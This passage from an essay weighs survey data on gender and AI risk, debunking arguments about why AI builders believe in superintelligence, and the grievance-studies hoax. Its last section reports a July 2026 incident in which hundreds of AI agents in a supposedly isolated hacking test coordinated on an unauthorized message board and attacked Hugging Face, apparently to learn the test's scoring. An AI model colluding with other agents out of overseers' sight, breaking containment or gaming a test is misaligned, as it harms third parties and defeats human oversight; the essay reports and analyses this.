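| US adults, February 2026 | 22% | 11% | 36% | 43% |

In all three surveys of the public, men and women differ more in their optimism about AI than in their fear of it. YouGov found women nine points less likely than men to expect good effects but only two points more likely to expect bad ones, a difference within the poll's margin of error. Women were more likely to choose "neither positive nor negative". In Pew's 2024 survey, 19 percent of women and 12 percent of men were not sure. Many women in these polls don't share men's enthusiasm for AI, but it is misleading to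 conclude that women are afraid of it.

The pattern is similar in Britain. In the December 2025 survey by Enock and Margetts, men were more enthusiastic than women about the benefits of large language models, less concerned about the risks, and more likely to think the benefits would outweigh the risks. Gender was the second-strongest predictor of attitudes, after how much people used the models.

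The gap among experts is much larger, but the sample has weaknesses. Only 12 percent of the people Pew tried to reach answered, and 21 percent of those who did, about 210 people, were women. A 27-point gap is too wide to be due to chance, but gender may not explain all of it. Pew's list ranged from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to meetings on the ethics and fairness of AI. If women were more likely than men to come from the ethics meetings, part of the gap would reflect a difference between people who build AI systems and people who study the harm those systems do. The type of employer probably matters less, since 63 percent of experts in private companies and 55 percent of those in universities expected good effects.

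### Jobs, privacy and abuse

The gaps mostly shrank when Pew asked about particular dangers, and McClain and colleagues found only minimal differences between men and women in the general public on most of them. The clearest exception was the loss of human connection, which greatly worried 63 percent of women and 52 percent of men. Among experts, women were far more worried than men about misuse of data, bias and inaccurate information. But female and male experts felt much the same about job loss, which is surprising because people often attribute women's unease about AI to their jobs.

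In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women were 57 percent of the people who named the erosion of creativity as a risk of AI and 54 percent of those who named job displacement, but only 46 percent of those who named bias. Among the experts Pew surveyed, by contrast, bias was one of the concerns on which women stood out. This may be because experts have seen biased systems at work, while members of the public have mostly read about them. The difference could also come from the survey methods, since Pew's respondents rated a list of worries, while those in the 2026 paper picked out the risks that seemed important to them.

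Women have good reason to worry about abuse. Euronews (2026) lists sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of real people, among the harms of AI that fall mostly on women. Enock and Margetts likewise link women's caution to earlier research on online harms, which affect women more. The closest item on Pew's list was the use of AI to impersonate people, which worried male and female experts about equally. But impersonation also includes scams that fake a relative's voice, and these deceive men too. To measure fear of sexual abuse, pollsters would have to ask about it directly.

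### Extinction and loss of control

In the largest poll on extinction, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Men and women gave broadly similar answers, though this comparison was made by eye, without a statistical test. The poll is more than three years old. Since then, AI agents have attacked Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown, so men's or women's opinions may have changed.

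More recent survey questions are relevant but don't settle the issue. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 35 percent of the public and 20 percent of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. Those figures combine men and women, and "major harm" could mean mass unemployment. In a later YouGov survey, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't specify AI, so some of them were presumably thinking of nuclear weapons.

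In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, women were 50.5 percent of the 1,400 people who named "loss of human agency" as a risk. Compared with men, then, women leaned more towards job displacement than towards loss of agency. That would be consistent with women worrying more than men about everyday harms and roughly as much about losing control. But the phrase is vague enough that it could describe a superintelligence that rules the world or a teenager who lets an app make all her decisions.

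Women are not more alarmed than men about every possible catastrophe. In a British survey that asked people to name three likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, about 9 percent named AI unprompted, and men were considerably more likely than women to name nuclear weapons. Because respondents could give only three answers, women who left out nuclear weapons may still have worried about them. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer women's views on extinction from their feelings about chatbots.

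### Risk, work, familiarity and trust

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro, Michael Alvarez and colleagues made the most careful attempt to explain women's scepticism, published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, they surveyed 3,049 people in Canada and the United States in November 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Women's average rating was about 11 percent higher than men's. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes women as 11 percent "more likely" to hold the view, but a difference in averages doesn't show how many more women hold it. Many women could have given slightly higher ratings, or a few could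 have given much higher ones.

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers offered a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the certain money shows a preference for avoiding risk. Women and men who made that choice differed in their views on AI, but the gap disappeared among people who chose the gamble.

That alone doesn't prove that dislike of risk causes scepticism, because cautious people may differ from people who take risks in other ways. So the researchers also ran an experiment that varied the probability that companies' use of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. When the gain in jobs was certain, men and women supported the companies about equally. As it became less probable, women's support fell faster than men's. This is the best evidence available about causes, since the researchers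 controlled the uncertainty themselves, but it concerns only jobs. A person who dislikes uncertain job effects ought to dislike a gamble between paradise and extinction even more, yet the 2023 YouGov poll found no obvious sign that women worried more about extinction than men did.

The same researchers think women are also more exposed to the harm AI may do at work. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to help them in their jobs or to replace them (Fortune, 2026). Male and female experts also gave Pew similar answers about job loss, which supports the same conclusion.

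Differences in familiarity with AI may also help explain the gap in concern. In June 2025 YouGov found that 19 percent of American men and 7 percent of women had used AI to help them write code, and 31 percent of men and 20 percent of women had used it to draft or check their writing. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, women reported more anxiety about AI than men did, and less use and knowledge of it. Knowledge was self-reported, so it may reflect confidence as much as understanding. But in YouGov's August 2025 poll, 11 percent of each sex used AI at least once a day.

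Unfamiliarity does not seem to be the main cause of the gap, because the gap was wider in percentage points among Pew's experts than among the public. All of these experts worked on AI in some way, and 98 percent had used a chatbot. Female experts were nearly twice as likely as male experts to expect bad effects. In the British survey, gender still helped to predict attitudes alongside how much people used the models, which suggests the same conclusion.

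Familiarity with AI safety research, by contrast, may increase fear of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried about catastrophic risk. The arguments may persuade people who hear them, or worried people may seek them out. Teaching more women to use AI might make them more comfortable with chatbots, while teaching them about AI safety might make them more afraid of superintelligence.

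George and Manalese (2025), in *The Gender Trust Gap in AI*, treat the difference as a matter of trust. Pew found that 58 percent of male experts and 30 percent of female experts thought AI would one day reach the point where they would let it make important decisions for them, as did 18 percent of men and 9 percent of women among the public. But distrust of AI is so close to wariness of it that one hardly explains the other. A better explanation would say why women trust AI less. Their views of its designers may help explain this. In Pew's data, half of the male experts but only 27 percent of the female experts thought that the people who design AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well. A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether the gap in general unease shrinks among men and women who give the same answer about designers.

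### The white male effect

Risk researchers noticed a similar gap long before chatbots. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of how Americans judged the danger of hazards such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men rated the risks lower than everyone else did. White women answered much as non-white men and women did, so biology was unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the difference came from about 30 percent of the white men, who judged the risks to be very low. They tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of the authorities than other people. The pattern became known as the white male effect.

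There are two main explanations for why some men are less concerned about technological risks. One is that they benefit more from dangerous technologies, have more control over them and are less likely to suffer when they fail. The other, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues developed, is that people play down dangers when taking them seriously would threaten their way of life or their standing in a group. A man who values enterprise and hierarchy may hear a warning about industry as an attack on people like him. A feminist critic could apply both explanations to AI builders, who are rich, mostly male and in control of the technology.

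The AI surveys show the expected pattern for gender but the reverse for race. Men see less risk than women, but white Americans are more worried about AI than other Americans. In Pew's 2024 survey, 54 percent of white adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 47 percent of Black and of Hispanic adults and 28 percent of Asian adults who speak English. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, white respondents were also more likely than Black or Hispanic respondents to expect AI to have bad effects on society.

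The findings on conservatism don't fit the white male effect either. In the older research on that effect, the men who saw little danger were conservative. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 study, found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that diagnoses illness. The result for AI in general leaned the same way but was too weak to be reliable. Men saw less risk than women in all three cases, so lower concern went with being male but not with being conservative.

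These figures don't rule out a white male effect among AI builders. White men could be less worried than everyone else, including white women, and averages for each race would not show this. Pew could not compare the experts by race because too few Black and Hispanic experts answered. Looking for the effect would require a survey with large enough groups of white and non-white men and women in the industry, and with questions about income, politics and trust in companies.

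### Counting believers in a mostly male field

People often point out that nearly everyone who talks about superintelligence is a man. Thelot, for example, described the main visionaries as overwhelmingly male. This is weak evidence that belief in superintelligence appeals more to men, because the field these visionaries come from is also mostly male.

Suppose a field has 800 men and 200 women, and 30 percent of each believe that superintelligence is coming soon. Then 240 men and 60 women believe it. Men make up 80 percent of both the believers and the doubters because they make up 80 percent of the field, even though the belief is unrelated to gender.

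Counting pessimists can wrongly suggest that men are more pessimistic about AI than women. Among the experts in Pew's survey, 12 percent of the roughly 750 men, or about 90, expected AI to have bad effects on the country, as did 23 percent of the roughly 210 women, or nearly 50. Men therefore made up roughly two-thirds of the pessimists, though women were almost twice as likely to be pessimistic.

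If a field has *M* men and *W* women, and a share *p* of the men and a share *q* of the women hold a view, men make up *Mp* / (*Mp* + *Wq*) of the believers. To show that the view appeals more to men, a critic has to show that *p* is larger than *q*. In the field of 800 men and 200 women, women would have to be four times as likely as men to hold the view to make up half of the believers.

The same caution applies to *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*. Women made up 54 percent of those who named job displacement, which would mean they named it at a higher rate than men if half the people surveyed were women, but at a lower rate if 60 percent were. Comparing risks within the survey is safer because the same people answered about each.

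Women make up less than a quarter of AI professionals worldwide, according to Euronews. Women in Tech, an advocacy group cited by Northeastern Global News, estimated in 2025 that women held about a quarter of technology jobs and less than a fifth of senior leadership roles. Women were also 21 percent of the AI experts Pew surveyed, but Pew warns that it did not design the sample to measure the workforce. The lower share of women in leadership affects any count of famous believers in superintelligence, because journalists quote founders and chief executives far more often than ordinary researchers.

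The gender balance in AI safety is harder to measure. Safety researchers work in companies, universities and nonprofits under many job titles, and some come from philosophy or policy instead of computer science, so the figure for AI as a whole is a poor substitute. The best-known people who warn of a catastrophe are men, but we can infer very little from this without knowing the gender balance among safety researchers and what proportion of the men and of the women expect a catastrophe.

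### Two opposite conclusions

Critics of AI builders may cite women's greater concern in surveys as evidence that the men who build AI discount its dangers. Defenders may argue that if women fear an AI catastrophe as much as men do, the fear can't be a masculine fantasy.

Men and women differ in their concern about AI, but either group could be wrong, so the critic has to show that women judge the risk better. Researchers could test this by asking men and women who build AI to forecast outcomes over the next year or two, such as how often a system will leak private data, and then checking whose forecasts were closer. Answers to Pew's question about the next 20 years can't be checked until the 2040s. The critic must also compare men and women in similar jobs, because otherwise the gap may reflect who works on ethics and who works on products.

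Some of the loudest warnings of extinction come from men who build AI, such as Hinton and Bengio. Female experts stood out for their worry about misuse of data, bias and false information, so if male builders are ignoring any dangers, these are the most likely ones. The critic's strongest evidence is on the narrower question of whether designers listen to women. Female experts are much less likely than male experts to think that they do, and women are in a better position to know. Men in the field may well be overestimating how much attention women's views get.

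The opponent needs evidence about fear of catastrophe in particular, which polls on general unease don't provide. The 2023 YouGov poll provides some. If men and women were about equally concerned that AI would end the human race, then that fear is not limited to men.

But the projection argument was about powerful men, and a poll of the public includes hardly any of them. Millions of women could worry about extinction because they have read the news, while a few founders worry because they imagine a machine like themselves. To answer the projection argument, an opponent would need to compare male and female founders and researchers who know the same arguments about AI risk, and ask what persuaded them. If the women were as worried as the men and gave the same reasons, there would be little left for projection to explain. If the women were much less worried, critics would have better evidence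 of projection than any survey now provides, though the women could still be wrong about the risk.

A critic might answer that women can share a masculinist fantasy too. But then the critique would be compatible with any answer women gave in polls, so their doubts about AI couldn't count as evidence for it.

The survey results fit the critique's account of salvation somewhat better than its account of doom. Men are consistently more likely to expect AI to do good, and the difference is largest among people who work on AI. Still, the hopes Pew asked about are fairly ordinary. Among the public, for instance, 54 percent of men and 34 percent of women expected AI to improve medical care. Testing whether men are also keener to leave the body would require asking both men and women whether they want their minds uploaded to a computer.

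## Whether explaining a belief counts against it

If every man who works on superintelligence secretly wanted to make a mind without a mother, that would be a remarkable fact about the men, but it would not tell us whether a machine will ever outthink them. People longed to fly for thousands of years, and a critic could easily have described the longing as a wish to escape the earth and the body. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Alchemists longed just as much to turn lead into gold, and none of their recipes worked. Because the longing was there in both cases, predicting which project would succeed required studying wings and metals.

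The objection to the feminist critique is that it explains why men might believe in superintelligence without showing that they are wrong. The objection applies to fears of superintelligence as well as hopes for it. Kielos-Marçal's article dismisses anxiety about AI as "just" patriarchy's fear of itself, but the anxiety could have that source and still be justified.

### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

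The writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis named this mistake in the 1940s. His essay "Bulverism" introduces Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary thinker who discovered his method at age five while listening to his parents. His father insisted that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he could assume his opponents were wrong and explain how they had become so silly, without ever refuting them.

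Bulver's father may have enjoyed making pronouncements about triangles because he was a man, but he was right about them. Lewis's rule was that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain why. If a man does his accounts and finds that he has a large balance, you can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his sums, not by examining his character. If the sums are wrong, his wishes may then explain the error.

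Bulverism is one kind of genetic fallacy. Another is accepting a claim because you like where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The dream gave chemists little reason to believe in the ring and no reason to reject it. They accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

People who worry about AI have complained of Bulverism for years, though not always by name. Scott Alexander made this complaint against Ted Chiang in a parody about Einstein and greedy stars. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell objected to critics who call the worriers Luddites, pointing out that the label would also have to cover Alan Turing and Bill Gates. Even if the label fit, it would describe an attitude to machines without answering the worry.

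But people who worry about superintelligence also attribute their opponents' beliefs to motives. They often say that engineers dismiss the danger because their salaries depend on doing so. Feminist critics can be explained in the same way. Scholars in the humanities have lost students, money and prestige to computing, so they have an obvious reason to want the engineers' grandest project to be a neurotic fantasy. Lewis noticed that such explanations can go on forever, since capitalists and communists can each attribute the other's economics to self-interest. If a motive were enough to discredit a belief, no one's belief about superintelligence would be credible.

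### When the origin of a belief matters

Lewis's advice to do the sums works only for someone who can see the accounts. Most people can't check a forecast about superintelligence, because it depends on the behaviour of unreleased systems and on technical arguments that specialists dispute, so they have to decide whom to trust. If you had to take another person's word for his bank balance, it would be sensible to ask whether he is a wishful thinker.

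Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is not sympathetic to the feminist critique, made a similar concession in a 2008 blog post on the genetic fallacy. He agreed that what first caused a belief is different from everything that now supports it, but he thought it would be strange to ignore causes altogether. People who can't follow a chess computer's calculations still trust its move, because they know what kind of process produced it.

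Philosophers have turned this thought into what they call a debunking argument. Guy Kahane, in "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011), gives it two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some cause explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That cause is "off-track", meaning that it does not track whether the claim is true.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates this with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that their belief comes only from the pill should stop relying on it until they have looked the battle up. Napoleon did lose, so the belief was true. Learning about the pill removed the person's reason for holding it but gave no evidence about whether Napoleon lost.

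A feminist critic could argue in the same way that AI builders expect superintelligence because they wish for transcendence, and that this wish would have led them to expect superintelligence whether or not it was coming. If both premises are true, the builders' expectation is unjustified, though it could still turn out to be correct.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim about superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being true before hearing from any expert. Suppose also that experts assert 80 percent of such claims that are true and 20 percent of those that are false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true, and experts assert 80 of them. The other 900 are false, and experts assert 180 of those. Experts therefore assert 260 claims, of which 80 are true. After hearing an expert assert the claim, the listener should raise their estimate from 10 percent to about 31 percent.

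Now suppose the experts want the claim to be true so badly that they assert it 80 percent of the time whether or not it is true. They still assert 80 of the 100 true claims, but also 720 of the 900 false ones. Only 80 of those 800 assertions are true, which is the same 10 percent as among all the claims, so an expert's assertion shouldn't change how likely you think the claim is.

A weaker wish has less effect. If it leads experts to assert half of the false claims instead of 20 percent of them, your estimate should rise to about 15 percent. The experts' assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio between how often they assert true claims and how often they assert false ones. That ratio is 4 for the sober experts, 1.6 for those with the weaker wish and 1 for the wishful ones.

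The number of experts matters only if their judgement has some value. A second sober expert who reached the same view independently would raise your estimate from 31 percent to 64 percent, but a thousand wishful experts would leave it at the original 10 percent. A critic could therefore use the fact that the field is mostly male, if she could show that the men share the wish. She would then have a reason to give more weight to experts who don't share it.

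The estimate never falls below 10 percent, because the experts' wish for the claim to be true cancels the support their testimony gave it but is not evidence against it. A critic who says superintelligence is impossible needs an argument about what machines can do.

### Whether the builders' beliefs are off-track

Both premises need evidence, and the first is hard to support. Even Cohn, who heard jokes about missiles all summer, refused to infer individual men's motives from their imagery. AI builders' talk of "mind children" is no better evidence of why they hold their beliefs.

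One way to test the second premise is to see whether the belief changes with the evidence. Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The language models that had just appeared can explain why he changed his view then, whereas a lifelong wish to create a mind can't by itself. Yudkowsky's history also fits the premise poorly, since he first wanted superintelligence and later came to fear it.

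Ray Kurzweil is a better candidate for debunking. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045, and in 2024 he gave the same date in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He has also said that he hopes to live forever and wants to recreate his dead father as a computer program. Keeping the same date for two decades may mean that he isn't responding to the evidence, though he would reply that the evidence has gone as he expected. But if wishful thinking does explain the fixed date, it seems to come from grief for his father and fear of dying, which women feel too.

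Debunking has even less effect on reasoning that anyone can inspect. Readers can check the premises of I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines, or of the argument for instrumental convergence, without trusting the person who wrote them. Good's argument would be no better or worse if he had devised it to impress his colleagues.

The one exception is when everyone who has worked on a question wanted the same answer. Clever people who badly want a conclusion can usually find an argument for it, and the flaw may be hard to see, so a reader who finds no mistake in their arguments should be a little less reassured than usual. The remedy is to have people who don't share that wish look for the mistake.

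### Which ideas get funded, heard and imagined

A critic can also answer the objection by saying that her critique is about which questions researchers ask, whose answers they hear and which futures they can imagine, and that she was not trying to refute anybody. Zylinska, for instance, calls "the end of man" a diagnosis of a political condition.

The philosopher Sandra Harding supplied much of the theory for this reply. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), she argued that scientists apply their strictest methods too late, after somebody has already decided which problems deserve study and which hypotheses are worth testing. If everyone in a field shares an outlook, their tests won't reveal how it shaped those choices. Harding therefore asked for "strong objectivity", which means examining researchers' assumptions as critically as their results. She thought researchers could do this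 well by starting from the lives of people their field had left out, such as women who do unpaid care work.

Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) explains how a shared outlook can also affect what counts as evidence. Her example is chipped stones found with early human remains. An archaeologist who assumes that male hunting drove human evolution will see tools for killing and butchering animals, while one who assumes that women's gathering was more important will see tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones fit both accounts, and the archaeologist's background assumption determines which one they are taken to support. Similarly, an AI's high scores on tests designed for people are evidence of general intelligence only if the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

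Longino thought a scientific community becomes more objective when its members can criticize one another's assumptions. The community needs public venues for criticism, standards that both sides share, a willingness to change in response, and roughly equal intellectual authority among its members, so that people don't lose an argument merely because they lack power. A company that keeps its research secret and hires people with similar backgrounds would do badly on at least two of these requirements, whatever its employees' motives.

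Amia Srinivasan's "Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking" (2019) explains why the history of an idea can matter even when it doesn't debunk the idea. A genealogy is an account of how an idea or practice arose. Some people use genealogies to ask whether a belief is justified. Srinivasan argues that critical genealogists such as Nietzsche and Foucault also ask what our ways of representing the world do, including whose interests they serve and what they make seem natural. Someone who learns this may decide to represent the world differently and so help to change it.

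None of this commits the genetic fallacy, because the conclusion is about attention, power or a particular assumption. "Male founders' hopes decide which AI projects get money" can be true even if every one of those projects works. It is a factual claim, so a critic has to support it with grant records or a comparison with what other people would have funded. In Longino's kind of criticism, the critic names an assumption and invites everyone to examine it. If it turns out to be unsupported, the lack of support counts against it just as much as it would if women had made the assumption.

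A critic who gives this reply can show that hardly anyone studied an alternative, but not that the alternative is right. She also cannot conclude that superintelligence is a fantasy, because a one-sided research programme can still achieve its goal.

The reply does have one modest consequence for belief. Suppose there are a hundred sound considerations about whether superintelligence is coming, fifty on each side. Funders who expect it pay for research that uncovers forty in favour and ten against. A reader who adds them up will think the case is four to one in favour, even though every item is accurate. If a critic could show that this has happened, the sensible response would be to fund research on the neglected side, though the reader wouldn't know in advance what it would find.

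### The hoax paper in *Feminist Theory*

People who think the feminist critique has no standards sometimes cite *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, a hoax paper by Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose. In *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), the three explain that they spent ten months writing 20 papers they considered absurd or unethical, including this one, and sent them to journals in fields such as gender studies. They went public in October 2018, when journalists were close to exposing them. By then journals had accepted seven of the papers and published four of those. Six had failed, and seven, including the one on AI, were still unresolved.

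The AI paper appeared under the name of Stephanie Moore, an invented scholar without a university post. It borrows the term "masculine imaginary" from the French philosopher Luce Irigaray for the masculinist thinking that AI supposedly absorbs, which it describes as rigid, linear, dominant in culture and silencing to women. It mainly criticizes a book chapter by Phil Torres, who thought humanity might survive only under a "friendly supersingleton", a world government run by a benevolent superintelligence. The paper argues that researchers who describe safety as a "control problem" already think like rulers, and that a machine they try to control will learn to control others.

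After its version of the projection argument, the paper adopts the sociologist Bruno Latour's interpretation of *Frankenstein*, that Victor's real crime was abandoning his creature. It closes by saying "We need more fluidity" and asking AI researchers to give emotion and empathy a place beside science.

Much of this is hard to follow, as the hoaxers intended. The paper also lists Steven Pinker among thinkers "concerned about AI risk", although it quotes the passage in which he makes fun of such concerns. A well-informed reviewer should have caught this mistake.

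But some of the paper is sensible. It cites a real 2017 study in *Science*, which found that software trained on ordinary text picks up human stereotypes. Its objection to Torres's world government is also reasonable, since he describes a ruler that people could neither influence nor remove. Rejecting these points because the hoaxers didn't mean them would be another genetic fallacy. In *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, a reply to the three hoaxers, Cole complains that they never tested whether the ideas they thought ludicrous were in fact ludicrous.

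The hoaxers, Pluckrose and colleagues, also summarize the paper inaccurately. They say its thesis is that AI should learn "irrationalist knowledges" and then receive control over humanity. The paper praises the irrational, but it never proposes putting a machine in charge, and it attacks Torres at length for proposing that.

Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, found the same pattern in several other papers, though he did not examine this one. For example, Pluckrose later told newspaper readers that one paper proposed that teachers chain white students to the floor. The paper suggested inviting students to sit on the floor or to wear "(light) chains", and stressed that they could refuse. Cole suggests that the three, who were writing in a hurry, misremembered their own work, but admits that this is speculation.

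### What the reviewers said

The only evidence that reviewers liked the AI paper is a letter that Boghossian and colleagues posted with it. In the letter, dated 17 July 2018, an administrative assistant at *Feminist Theory* says that two experts reviewed the paper, thought it "a strong piece" and suggested minor revisions. The assistant says their comments are at the bottom, but only a request to shorten the paper and follow the journal's requirements appears there.

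The comment on the AI paper is very unusual for this project. It has 11 words and doesn't mention the paper's argument. Lagerspetz (2020), a Finnish sociologist who analysed the published correspondence, counted 37 reviews of the hoax papers, with an average length of 1,037 words. *Feminist Theory* could also be more demanding. When the hoaxers sent it a feminist paper based on a chapter of *Mein Kampf*, one reviewer was "extremely sympathetic" to the argument but would not recommend publication. Two reviewers may have approved the AI paper without any criticism, or the assistant may have forgotten to paste in what they wrote.

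A third possibility is that the journal rejected the AI paper without sending it to reviewers. *What the 'grievance studies' hoax is really about* (2018), by the gender scholar Phipps, reports that editors of one targeted journal said they had done this to a paper that the hoaxers claimed they had been asked to revise and resubmit. The hoaxers list three papers with that status and quote reviewers at length for the other two, so the AI paper could be the one the editors meant. But Phipps doesn't name the journal, and the posted letter, which has a manuscript number, contradicts this, so only the journal's records could settle the matter.

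It is also unclear which version the reviewers saw, if they saw one. Lagerspetz notes that the hoaxers published only the final text of each paper, and that some papers had changed a great deal. The AI paper's references list web pages accessed on 17 July 2018, the day of the journal's decision, so the posted text may be a revision.

*Feminist Theory* never accepted or published the paper. Boghossian and colleagues list it as awaiting a decision after a first round of review, and their project ended before the journal made one.

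### What one unpublished hoax can show

If the letter is accurate, it is embarrassing for the journal. Some of the hoaxers' other papers contained invented data, which reviewers can rarely detect. This paper contained no data, so all its faults were visible in the text, and two experts who found nothing to correct, not even the remark about Pinker, reviewed it poorly.

It is much weaker evidence about feminist work on AI in general. The project had no control group, as Phipps points out, so nobody knows whether editors in other fields would have done better, though there is some reason to doubt it. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent a deliberately flawed scientific paper to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. Many of those journals had low standards, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result shows that bad papers get published outside gender studies too.

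As with wishful experts, a hoax is evidence of low standards in one field only to the extent that it would have failed in a field with good standards. The totals don't suggest an easy success, either. Lagerspetz found that two-thirds of the 21 final decisions the hoaxers received were rejections. They said that 80 percent of their papers had gone to full peer review, but he counted 11 out of 19, or 58 percent. He also thinks the project partly measured how well three outsiders could learn to write for a new field with reviewers coaching them.

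Kind words from a journal can also mean less than they seem to. In Sociologists for Women in Society's *Gender & Society Releases Statement on Hoax Paper*, a deputy editor of another targeted journal says that her colleagues had taken the author for a graduate student who needed mentoring and had sent 13 pages of feedback. The project was inspired by the physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 parody in the journal *Social Text*. al-Gharbi (2018), in *sokal squared grievance studies hoax*, quotes Sokal as saying that little follows from the mere fact that a journal published his parody, so even less follows from a paper that no journal published.

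The affair produced much Bulverism on both sides. One of the hoax papers, which the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* accepted, argued that people who hoax social justice scholars are ignorant and want to preserve their privilege. Phipps suggests that the three hoaxers "may be harbouring some grievances themselves". Lagerspetz observes that they never said who paid for the project, and suspects the money came from conservative opponents of gender studies. Phipps and Lagerspetz may be right, but the missing control group would be just as serious a flaw, and the mistake about Pinker just as careless, whatever the hoaxers' motives.

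### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face allows the objection to be tested on evidence rather than forecasts. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board during a test of hacking ability. METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

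Suppose a critic showed that everyone who investigated the attack was a man with a lifelong fantasy about rebellious machines. The server records would be the same, and METR's account could still be checked against them. The account is right if the records show agents passing one another instructions for the break-in, and wrong if they show that a human employee directed the attack, whatever the investigators felt about machines.

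But the public can't read all of those records, so most people still have to rely on testimony, and motives matter when judging testimony. OpenAI might like to seem powerful, but a company whose product has attacked another firm has stronger reasons to play the incident down. METR's work seems more important if AI is dangerous. Hugging Face had little to gain from announcing that intruders had broken in, and it did so before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. These interests differ, and it is hard to think of one wish that would have led all three to tell the same false story. They are closer to the several sober witnesses in the earlier example than to the crowd of wishful ones.

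It is more reasonable to doubt METR's interpretation than the break-in itself. The investigation was brief, and METR had to use judgement to work out what the agents were trying to do. An investigator who expects machines to scheme may see scheming in an ambiguous message, just as Longino's archaeologist saw hunting in a chipped stone. The best check would be to have people with different expectations interpret the same messages.

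If METR's findings are right, hundreds of agents cooperated on a break-in that, as Amodei notes, nobody had asked them to commit. Russell's coffee robot was a warning about machines that do unrequested harm while pursuing an assigned task, and a critic could no longer dismiss that warning as male projection. The findings don't show that superintelligence is coming or that it would kill us.

She could still ask the questions that Harding and Longino recommend. Who decided to give so many agents a hacking test before making sure they were contained? Did anyone at the company object, and did the others listen? She might find that rivalry between firms, or a culture that admired daring and mocked caution, led OpenAI to rush. That would be a finding about masculinist ideals, and it would explain how the attack became possible. But it would also give people another reason to expect a further attack,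 so it would not debunk the fear of AI.
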